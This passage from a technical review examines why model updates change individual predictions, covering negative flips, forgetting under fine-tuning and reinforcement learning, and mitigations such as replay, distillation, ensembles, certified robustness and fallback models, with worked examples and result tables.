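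Sheng and Lu also tested indicators that use the new model or compare it with the old one. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, with values of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and was usually sufficient for school mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two models rated the same written answer often helped, improving predictions for three of the five updates on MATH. No indicator was best for every task and update, and combinations rarely did better than the best single indicator. The programming results are especially uncertain because each HumanEval comparison contained only 10 to 17 lost answers.

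For multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu separately report the difference between the two models' probabilities for the options, because this measure mostly detects that the answer has changed. It reached almost perfect values of 0.94 to 1.00 on MMLU-Pro, but the test included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, so any change of answer was a loss by definition.

People who use these models on new questions don't know which of the old model's answers were correct. Without that information, the predictive value of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from above 0.8 to about 0.6, because low confidence also flagged questions that the old model had already got wrong. This limits how well a system could decide when to fall back on the old model.

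These results cannot be attributed to new training data alone, because the models also changed in other ways. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 have more parameters and wider layers than their predecessors, and Mistral's new version has a larger vocabulary. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 in their image experiments, the negative flip rate was 4.89% even though the training data stayed the same. The language model comparisons also lack a second training run of the same model, which would show how many answers change without any intended update. They do not distinguish new versions trained from scratch from any that continued from the old parameters. All the language models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates may differ for the much larger systems of 2026.

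## How further training of an existing model overwrites old predictions

Continued training, also called fine-tuning, starts from the old model's parameters instead of random ones and adjusts them to new examples, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. The same parameters produce the scores of all inputs, so adjusting them for one input also changes the scores of others. This can reverse the label of an unchanged old input even when no new example contradicts that label. The new example that causes the reversal need not look like the old input, lie close to it, or resemble it statistically.

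### The effect of one training step

A step of gradient descent on a new example subtracts η times the gradient of that example's loss from the parameters w, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the score s of an old input changes by approximately

$$\Delta s(x_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_w s(x_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_w \ell(x_{\text{new}}, y_{\text{new}})$$

The first gradient lists how strongly each parameter affects the old input's score, and the second lists how strongly each parameter affects the new example's loss ℓ. The dot denotes their inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The old score falls if the inner product is positive and, to this approximation, does not change if it is zero.

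For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, −0.5) and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Input A = (1, 1.5) scores 0.25 and is correctly classified as positive. Input B = (2, 1) scores 1.5, but its true class is negative. If the loss on B rises by 1 for each increase of 1 in its score, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is B itself. One gradient descent step with learning rate η = 0.2 therefore subtracts 0.2B from the weights.

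| Weights | Score of A (should be positive) | Score of B (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Old: (1, −0.5) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| After one step on B: (0.6, −0.7) | −0.45 | 0.5 |
| After two steps on B: (0.2, −0.9) | −1.15 | −0.5 |
| Another possible setting: (−1, 1) | 0.5 | −1 |

After one step, A has the wrong label and B still doesn't have the right one. The formula is exact for a linear classifier. The inner product of A and B is 3.5, so A's score falls by 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.7. That is less than B's fall of 1.0, but A was much closer to the boundary. Lack of capacity isn't the cause, because the last row shows that some weights classify both inputs correctly, but training on B alone doesn't lead to those weights.

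### A correction that breaks another answer

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, found the same pattern in FLAN-T5, a language model. They fine-tuned it on a multiple-choice question about public relations until its answer changed from "Media Release", which the benchmark counts as wrong, to "Behavior study". The update also changed its answer on whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates, a question from its earlier training. The model had correctly answered "duplicates", but afterward it answered "not duplicates".

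The raw scores of the first output word show how this happened. On the public relations question, the update lowered the score of "not" by 3.38 and that of "duplicates" by 3.78. Neither word had a realistic chance of being the answer there, so the shift did no harm. About a tenth of it carried over to the question about losing weight, where "not" fell by 0.26 and "duplicates" by 0.40. This moved "duplicates" from just 0.07 ahead of "not" to 0.07 behind it.

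### Learning and forgetting within one run

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) traces research on this problem back to McCloskey and Cohen, who wrote in 1989 about "catastrophic interference" in networks that learn one task after another. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

A network can forget examples even while training on a single task, because every training step updates an existing model. Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events, in which a network classifies a training example correctly after one epoch and misclassifies it after the next. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) reports their result for CIFAR-10. The network learned about 15,000 of the 50,000 training images and never forgot them, while its predictions for the other 35,000 or so were unstable. The paper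 also cites a finding that the examples whose predicted labels change most often during training tend to be the ones that become negative flips between model versions.

Adam and colleagues tested how much of this instability comes from conflicting gradients. They trained a small network on 1,000 house-number images from SVHN, using all the images at every step. For many images, the inner product of the image's loss gradient and the average gradient was negative, so a step that lowered the average loss raised the loss on that image. They then trained with each average gradient replaced by the closest direction that conflicted with none of the 1,000 images. Both ordinary training and the modified training reached 100% training accuracy. They produced similar numbers of negative flips between epochs until about epoch 6,000, after which the number rose rapidly with ordinary training only.

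The constraint prevented many negative flips but not all. One reason is that a prediction can become wrong even as the loss on that example falls. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.40, a second class 0.38 and a third 0.22. If a training step changes these to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13, the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.87, because it depends only on the true class's probability, but the model now predicts the second class.

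### Fine-tuned language models

After learning to predict text, language models go through several more rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers itself, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

Chen and colleagues trained models both ways on one task, then measured accuracy on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two tests of safe behaviour. A larger model generated the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

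| Model | New task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on new task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
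| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These are changes in average accuracy, so a drop near zero doesn't rule out negative flips. A large drop also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored lost abilities.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Because a lower test score may only reflect a changed answer format, they also compared how the models internally represent unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the representations are arranged as in the original model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and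 the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56.

Both groups attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own answers, so making the correct ones more probable takes only a modest change. Answers from elsewhere may be ones it would almost never generate. Shenfeld and colleagues separated this from a second difference, which is that reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from wrong answers. A version trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as the full method, while training on outside answers, both right and wrong, was similar to supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning causes little or no forgetting if the model generates a new set of training answers before each epoch. A single set generated at the start did not have this effect.

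Later work limits the claim. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a sequence of tasks still causes catastrophic forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of models that control robots, forgetting stayed low only if the model learned from its own actions, was large and pretrained, and was trained by changing only a small set of added parameters. Chen and colleagues had already found, in a simulation with bell curves, that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

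### Does a change in outputs predict forgetting?

The two groups disagree about whether one number can predict how much a model forgets. The number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities, averaged over inputs from the new task:

$$D(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y) \log \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

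The KL divergence between the model's old and new probabilities is zero if they are identical. If the probabilities of two answers change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51. Calculating it takes no data from old tasks, so it would be convenient if it worked.

Shenfeld and colleagues developed the idea on a small network that had learned from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. They fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a 4, so there were many perfect solutions. Suppose that, for an even digit, the old network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. One perfect solution raises every even label to 0.2 and drops the odd ones to zero. Another always answers "0". The divergence, calculated with the new probabilities first so that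 it stays finite, is 0.22 for the first solution and 1.83 for the second.

The results from all the training methods fell on one curve, a quadratic function of the divergence that explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, it explained 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect solution closest to the old network and used it for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They also linked the divergence to interference between gradients, because the steps that changed the outputs most on digits tended to point towards a higher loss on clothing.

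Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. This is not directly comparable with the 71%, which comes from fitting a curve. Pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation, because divergence had a different scale for each task. When a small Llama model learned from its own initial answers, divergence was 797 for arithmetic puzzles and 39 for general knowledge, but the puzzles caused less forgetting (25.3 points against 34.6).

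Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because the order was sometimes wrong within a single task. On general knowledge, the same Llama model had a divergence of 48 and lost 28.9 points after learning from a larger model's answers, so it diverged more than it did with its own answers but forgot less. Both papers report that reinforcement learning combines small divergence with little forgetting, but they differ on whether divergence also ranks the supervised methods correctly.

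Tests in two 2026 papers have not settled the question. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* found that scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, and each comparison covered only six training methods. The evidence on model size also conflicts. Larger models lost less in the first paper, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

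Even a perfect relationship would predict only the total amount of forgetting. Sheng and Lu point out that both groups studied this total, which doesn't identify the individual answers that will change.

### Forecasting which examples will be lost

Checking every old example after every update takes a lot of computation, so Jin and Ren tried to predict which correct answers would be lost. They corrected a model's errors one at a time, recorded which old answers each correction made wrong, and trained a second model to predict these losses for new corrections. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted losses that occurred with the share of actual losses that were predicted. A perfect score is 100.

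The interference formula works fairly well when training changes only the last layer, where the gradients are easy to calculate. A forecast based on it scored 70 for BART0, a language model with 400 million parameters, and 68 for FLAN-T5, which has 780 million. When training changed all the parameters, the same last-layer calculation scored only 43 for BART0 and 13 for FLAN-T5. A learned measure of similarity between examples scored 67 and 52, compared with 56 and 48 for simply predicting that the most frequently lost examples would be lost again.

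*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) explains why that simple rule is hard to beat. Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much each task raised the loss on about 140,000 documents of the kind the model was first trained on. They put the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. Multiplying one number for the task by one number for the document explained more than half of the variation in the table. In this pattern, the same documents are always forgotten most, whatever the task. A sum of three such patterns explained more than 69% of the variation. These patterns generally fit less well for newer and more capable model families.

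By contrast, similarity between a task and a document hardly predicted forgetting. In a smaller OLMo model, forgetting had a correlation of −0.05 with shared wording and 0.06 with the inner product of gradients. The weak correlation with gradients is a reason for caution in applying the interference formula to fine-tuning. The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change along the way.

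Because the table is regular, forgetting can be predicted from a few measurements. After fine-tuning a model on a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on only 30 old examples and predicted the rest of the row from earlier tasks, much as a shop predicts a customer's tastes from those of other customers. Their predictions of which correct answers would be lost reached an F1 of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing, but fell to 43 on tasks of a different kind. A simpler model that added one number for the task and one for the example reached 56 on familiar tasks, so most of the predictive accuracy there comes from differences in how easily examples are forgotten in general.

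### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight example, this means correcting A as well as B. Training can alternate between the two, skipping either one when its label is already correct. If each correction changes the weights by adding or subtracting 0.2 times the input, they reach (−0.4, 0.6) after 17 corrections. A then scores 0.5 and B scores −0.2, so both labels are correct.

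Jin and Ren used replay while correcting a series of errors in their first set of models. Every few steps, the model also trained on four or eight old examples, with its own old outputs as the target. The table shows how far the share of correct old answers fell, relative to its starting value, for each way of choosing the examples. The method in the last column requires checking all the old examples after each correction, which replay is supposed to avoid.

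| Model | Parameters trained | No replay | Random examples | Examples forecast to be lost | Examples actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 | All | 9.3% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million | All | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million | Small added set | 5.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | Small added set | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Random replay is inefficient because a single correction breaks only 1% to 10% of the old answers, so most of the replayed examples were not at risk. The figures may overstate the benefit of targeted replay, since the examples available for replay were also used to measure forgetting, although Jin and Ren report the same trends on separate data. In their second paper, they measured forgetting only on documents that the model never replayed, and choosing documents by forecast still reduced forgetting significantly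 compared with random choice in most tests.

Replay protects an old prediction only if the replayed examples require similar parameter values. In the second paper, targeted replay did not significantly improve OLMo-7B-Instruct's results on separate benchmark tasks. Replay also requires the old data, which a company may have deleted or never owned. New corrections need protection too. More than 95% worked immediately, but by the end of the series the FLAN-T5 models had kept only 67% to 85%, depending on the model and the kind of replay.

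### Penalising change

If the old data are unavailable during the update, training can penalise movement away from the old parameters instead. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, minimises

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the old predictions are to parameter i. Calculating $F_i$ requires old data only once, before the update.

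A small change in parameters can still be harmful. In the two-weight example, subtracting 0.3 times B from the weights is the shortest change that brings B's score down to zero. Its length is 0.67, and it lowers A's score from 0.25 to −0.8. Weighting the penalty by A's sensitivity to each weight helps only a little, leaving A at −0.65. Lowering the first weight by 1.125 and raising the second by 0.75 would also bring B to zero, but would keep A at exactly 0.25 because the two effects on A cancel. However, that change is twice as long, and a penalty that treats each parameter separately can't account for the cancellation.

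Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same mismatch in their digit and clothing network. The divergence in outputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the sensitivity-weighted size of the parameter change and 34% for the plain sum of absolute changes. Some large parameter changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones did. Shenfeld and colleagues still call parameter penalties effective heuristics, but a small total change in parameters doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its old predictions.

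A penalty can instead apply to changes in the outputs. Reinforcement learning often penalizes divergence from the old model's outputs on the new task's inputs. Removing this penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found no large drop in performance without it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* attributes the weak protection to the penalty covering only the current task's inputs, while forgetting comes from changes on old tasks.

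## Methods that make predictions more consistent, and their costs

A classifier that gives every input the same label, even after retraining, is perfectly consistent, but the label carries no information. A useful method has to make labels more stable without losing much accuracy. Most of the methods below reduce accuracy somewhat, need more computation, or both. When we compare labels for nearby inputs, "close" means within a stated L-infinity or L2 distance. When we compare labels before and after retraining, the inputs are identical and only the model changes.

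### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging perturbation of each training image instead of the loss on the image itself:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} J(w,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

For each batch, adversarial training first uses projected gradient descent to search for perturbations of size at most ε that raise the current network's loss. It then takes an ordinary training step to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their original labels. Each batch needs a new search because the previous update changed the parameters. With seven attack steps, each update takes eight gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long, though making predictions takes no more computation than before.

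A small example shows why this can lower ordinary accuracy. Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 and indicates the true class 95% of the time. The second is 0.1 or −0.1 and always indicates it. Ordinary training can rely on the second number and reach 100% accuracy. But an attacker who can change each number by 0.2 can flip the sign of the second number, and with it any label that depends on that number. A robust classifier therefore has to use only the first number, which makes it 95% accurate with or without the attack.

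Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way against changes of 8/255. Its accuracy was 45.8% under their twenty-step attack and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Larger networks and more training images have since improved both figures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported about 74% under AutoAttack against changes of the same size, and about 94% on clean images, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They added computer-generated images to the training data, which fits the earlier result that robustness can need far more examples than accuracy does. Their network is still less accurate on clean images than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which can exceed 99%.

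The usual ImageNet test allows a change of only 4/255, and the highest accuracy Reznik and colleagues cite for that size in 2026 is 62%. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures aren't directly comparable because the images, the number of classes and the permitted change all differ.

All these figures come from attacks, so they are not guarantees.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a proof instead. It takes an existing classifier f and builds a new one, g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose f gives the winning label to a share of at least p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below

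$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change g's label. As before, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The proof is based on the worst case. Moving the input by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r. The winning label loses votes fastest if the copies with other labels all lie beyond a flat boundary and the input moves straight towards it. The winning label's share then falls from p to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when r equals R.

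When σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, because 99% of the area under a bell curve is less than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The winning label still has at least 91% of the votes at a distance of 0.25 from the original image, and at least 63% at a distance of 0.5.

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so p has to be replaced by a lower bound estimated from a sample. At 99.9% confidence, if 100 copies all get the same label, the bound is only 0.933 and the radius is 0.37. If 100,000 copies all do, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95. Certifying a single image can therefore take 100,000 runs of the network.

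Accuracy also falls, because f has to classify noisy images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. That smoothed classifier was 67% accurate on unperturbed images, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy further.

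### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate covers only one kind of change, up to a fixed size. The radius of 0.58 in the example is an L2 distance. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this radius allows about 2.7 brightness steps per value, so the certificate does not cover the standard L-infinity test, which allows up to 8 steps per value. For a typical ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, the same radius allows less than half a step per value.

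It also does not cover changes that are large in L2 distance but hard for a person to see, such as a one-pixel shift. Adversarial training has the same limitation, and in the video experiments by Shankar and colleagues it hardly reduced the loss of accuracy on neighbouring frames. Suppressing aliasing, as Michaeli and Soudry did, addresses shifts much more directly.

The certified radius guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so a misclassified image can have a large radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images whose certified label is also correct. The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier g. The network f on its own may still change its label after a much smaller perturbation.

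### Why copying the old model is no solution

Using a copy of the old model instead of a retrained one eliminates both negative flips and churn, because every prediction stays the same. But the copy also repeats every old error and cannot predict a class that was missing from the old training data, so an update is only worth making if it changes some predictions.

Any method that pulls the new model towards the old one risks suppressing corrections as well as new errors, so its negative flip rate means little without the new model's error rate. Readers can calculate the positive flip rate from the negative flip rate and both models' error rates, then use it to check whether the method suppressed corrections.

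### Distillation weighted towards correct answers

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Yan and colleagues adapted it to updates by giving more weight to training images that the old model classified correctly. Their focal distillation adds this penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\sum_i \big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[h_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i]\big)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s_{\text{new}}(x_i)-s_{\text{old}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

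Here $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' lists of class scores. The paper prints a minus sign before the sum, which must be a mistake because it would reward disagreement. Suppose the old model scores two classes 5.0 and 3.2, and the new one scores them 4.0 and 4.2. Half the squared distance is 1. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty is 6 if the old model's label was right and 1 if it was wrong.

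They tested this on two ResNet-18 networks trained on the same ImageNet images. The old network had an error rate of 30.24%. The first row of the table is ordinary retraining, and the row with α = 1 and β = 0 is ordinary distillation. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| α | β | Error of new model | Negative flips | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
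| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% | 2.40% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

With the best weights, negative flips fell by almost two thirds and the error rate hardly rose, but corrections also fell by two thirds. The extra weight on correct answers was meant to avoid this. It improved the balance compared with ordinary distillation, but the new model still repeated most of the old one's mistakes. One likely reason is that the weights depend on the true labels of the training images, and the network has no such labels for test images to separate the old answers worth keeping from the others. Leaving out the images that the old model got wrong (α = 0) worked poorly, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images.

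Losing corrections matters little when the new model is no better than the old one, but it matters more when the new model is much better. In one update, the old model was a ResNet-18 trained on half the images, and the new one was a ResNet-50 trained on all of them. Focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the new model's error rate from 23.8% to 27.9%. For every hundred images, it prevented about one new error but lost about five corrections. A weaker penalty might have been a better compromise, but the paper reports no other settings for this update.

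Giving more weight in the cross-entropy loss to examples the old model classified correctly, without copying its scores, was unreliable. Negative flips fell to 5.72% on ImageNet but rose from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs.

### Averaging over seeds

If the seed causes many of the changed labels, averaging the predictions of models trained with different seeds should remove them. Yan and colleagues replaced the old and new models with separate ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 networks each and averaged the class scores within each ensemble. The two ensembles shared only their training data, but negative flips fell to 1.70% and the error rate fell from 30% to about 26%.

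Higher accuracy explains only part of this improvement, because the relative rate also fell, from 30% for single networks to 9% for ensembles. When Yan and colleagues added more networks, the error rate soon levelled off, but negative flips kept falling.

However, every prediction requires running 16 networks instead of one. The full benefit also requires the old model to be an ensemble, so a company that has deployed a single network cannot get it at its next update. Zhao and colleagues developed ELODI, which trains one network to reproduce an ensemble's averaged scores. Each prediction then requires only that network, but developers still have to train the ensemble.

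Co-distillation avoids the need for a large ensemble. Bhojanapalli and colleagues train two networks at once on the same data, with a penalty for differences between their class probabilities, and then keep only one. If one network learns a pattern that depends on its random seed, the other probably doesn't, so the penalty discourages it. Training takes twice as much compute, but prediction takes the same amount as with a single network. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report lower churn than from training an ensemble and then distilling it, and sometimes higher accuracy.

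### Averaging over data samples

In the chemistry experiments, classifiers trained on different samples of molecules disagreed on 8% to 22% of the test molecules, and the seed was not the main cause. Prastalo and Jablonka compared their ensembles, in which five networks train on the same bootstrap sample, with bagging, in which each network trains on its own.

Suppose a molecule's score varies from run to run, with a variance of 4 from the training sample and 1 from the random seed. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample with different seeds reduces only the seed's part, from 1 to 0.2, so the total variance falls from 5 to 4.2. Averaging five networks that each have a separate sample and seed reduces the total to 1.

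The ensembles trained on fixed data hardly reduced churn on most datasets, but bagging with five networks reduced it by 40% to 54% on every dataset without lowering accuracy. This is consistent with the ImageNet result. Yan and colleagues kept the data fixed, so the variation between their models came from the training runs, and averaging over seeds could remove much of it.

The comparison gives bagging an advantage, however. Each ensemble was trained on one bootstrap sample, which contained about 63% of the available molecules. The five bagged networks were trained on five samples from the full pool, which together contained more than 99% of it. The training molecules therefore differed much less between two bagged classifiers than between two ensembles. Bagging averages out the variation caused by the experiment's resampling, but it cannot average over molecules that the laboratory never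 tested. For a laboratory that collects a new set, the reduction would probably be smaller than 40% to 54%. A stricter test would train each classifier on its own separately collected pool.

### Training two networks to agree

Twin-bootstrap, which Prastalo and Jablonka propose, combines bagging with the agreement penalty of co-distillation. It trains networks A and B together on separate bootstrap samples $S_A$ and $S_B$ and minimises

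$$\ell_A(S_A) + \ell_B(S_B) + \lambda\, D(p_A, p_B)$$

The first two terms are each network's cross-entropy loss on its own sample. D measures the difference between the two networks' class probabilities on molecules from both samples, so training also pushes each network to match the other on molecules whose labels it was not trained on. At prediction time, the method averages the two outputs. With λ = 0, it is bagging with two networks.

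Twin-bootstrap used about as much computation as two-network bagging and reduced churn by a further 45% at the median. The effect varied widely across datasets. Churn fell from 5.3% to 0.6% on BBB-Martins but rose from 12.8% to 14.1% on DILI, the smallest dataset, a difference too small to be statistically clear. Twin-bootstrap also made shortlists more stable. On AMES, it raised the average overlap between two lists of ten molecules from 0.03 to 0.49, while five-network bagging raised it only to 0.09.

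Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points on MOF-thermal, because λ was set too high for that dataset. Prastalo and Jablonka had chosen λ = 300 on BACE, as the largest value they tried that kept accuracy within two points of an ordinary network's, and then used it for every dataset. When they tuned λ for MOF-thermal, a value of about 15 removed the accuracy loss and still reduced churn by 9.2 points.

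If λ is too large, the classifier becomes consistent but useless. When ChemBERTa, a pretrained chemistry model, was fine-tuned on BBBP with λ = 300, churn fell from 4.7% to almost nothing because the model gave every molecule the more common label. Its accuracy was 78%, exactly the share of molecules with that label. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the same λ lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 61.8%. With λ = 10, accuracy was 87.2% and churn fell from 11.1% to 5.0%, so the method works on pretrained networks if λ is retuned.

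Twins reduce churn more when they share less data. Over 11 datasets, churn fell by an average of 10.1 points for twins with no shared molecules, 7.7 for twins with bootstrap samples (about 40% shared) and 5.3 for twins with identical data. But the twins with no shared molecules lost more than five points of accuracy on two datasets, while the other two types each lost that much on one.

### Preserving margins when classes are added

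Focal distillation helps less when the new model has to learn more classes. In Yan and colleagues' experiment with 500 old and 500 new ImageNet classes, it reduced negative flips on the old classes only from 8.05% to 7.07%. The method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* deals directly with the competition from new classes. During training, it adds a fixed bonus k to the score of every new class:

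$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y+\Delta_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\Delta_j}}, \qquad \Delta_j = \begin{cases} k & \text{if class } j \text{ is new}\\ 0 & \text{if class } j \text{ is old}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of class j. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 5.0 for the old class "cat" and 4.6 for the new class "dog". With a bonus of 1.5, the loss treats the dog score as 6.1, so the photograph counts as misclassified and training keeps widening the gap between the two scores. The photograph counts as correctly classified only once its cat score is more than 1.5 above its dog score. The bonus applies only during training, but the network keeps the wider margin afterwards.

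This lowers accuracy on the new classes. If dog is a new class, a photograph of a dog counts as correctly classified during training even when its dog score is slightly below its cat score, but without the bonus the model labels it a cat. Ricci and colleagues therefore add focal distillation from two models, the old model and a reference model trained on all the classes in the ordinary way. The reference model guides training on the new classes.

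The next table compares ordinary retraining with the version of the full method that matches class probabilities. Half of the test images belong to the new classes, so the error rate on those classes can be calculated from the other rates.

| Update | Negative flips | Error on old classes | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 both times | 14.0% → 9.3% | 40.4% → 34.3% | 37.8% → 42.8% |
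| ImageNet, ResNet-18 both times | 9.2% → 6.1% | 28.4% → 24.7% | 37.4% → 40.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 6.1% → 3.8% | 22.3% → 19.2% | 30.4% → 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer with only the last layer trained | 7.1% → 3.3% | 19.4% → 15.2% | 19.8% → 23.9% |

The overall error rate barely changed in three of the four updates, but the method shifted errors from the old classes to the new ones by 3.5 to 5 points, except when the new network was larger. This may suit a service whose users depend on the old classes, but it may be a poor choice if the update was meant to recognise the new ones.

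Each part of the method reduced negative flips on ImageNet, to 7.7% with the bonus alone and to between 7.6% and 8.1% with distillation alone. The full method had fewer negative flips than ELODI in all four updates, although ELODI used an ensemble of eight new models. The method needs tuning, however. The bonus was 4 for CIFAR-100 and 1.5 for ImageNet.

### Keeping the old model as a fallback

All these methods change how the new model is trained. Adam and colleagues instead leave training unchanged and run the old model alongside the new one. In the simplest version, the system uses the new model's label if that model is more confident, and the old model's label otherwise. This can never add a negative flip, because when both models are right, the system is right whichever label it uses. But it can discard a correction if the old model is confidently wrong. Adam and colleagues prove that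 accuracy won't fall below the new model's if both models are perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Comparing confidence alone fails when the new model is confidently wrong. A stricter version also compares each model's confidence in its final label, averaged over training, and uses the new label only if the new model scores higher on both measures. A third version trains a small network to combine the two models' outputs, with a distillation term that pushes its answers towards the old model's.

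In the experiments, the new model was trained on more data than the old one. The table gives negative flips for CIFAR-10, SVHN and FairFace (a set of face photographs).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 6.45% | 6.42% | 12.45% |
| Distillation from the old model | 4.35% | 3.98% | 7.24% |
| Ensembles of seven networks | 2.18% | 1.76% | 5.51% |
| Fallback on confidence | 2.53% | 1.95% | 5.78% |
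| Fallback on both measures | 2.02% | 1.37% | 5.08% |
| Learned combination with distillation | 0.63% | 0.32% | 2.64% |

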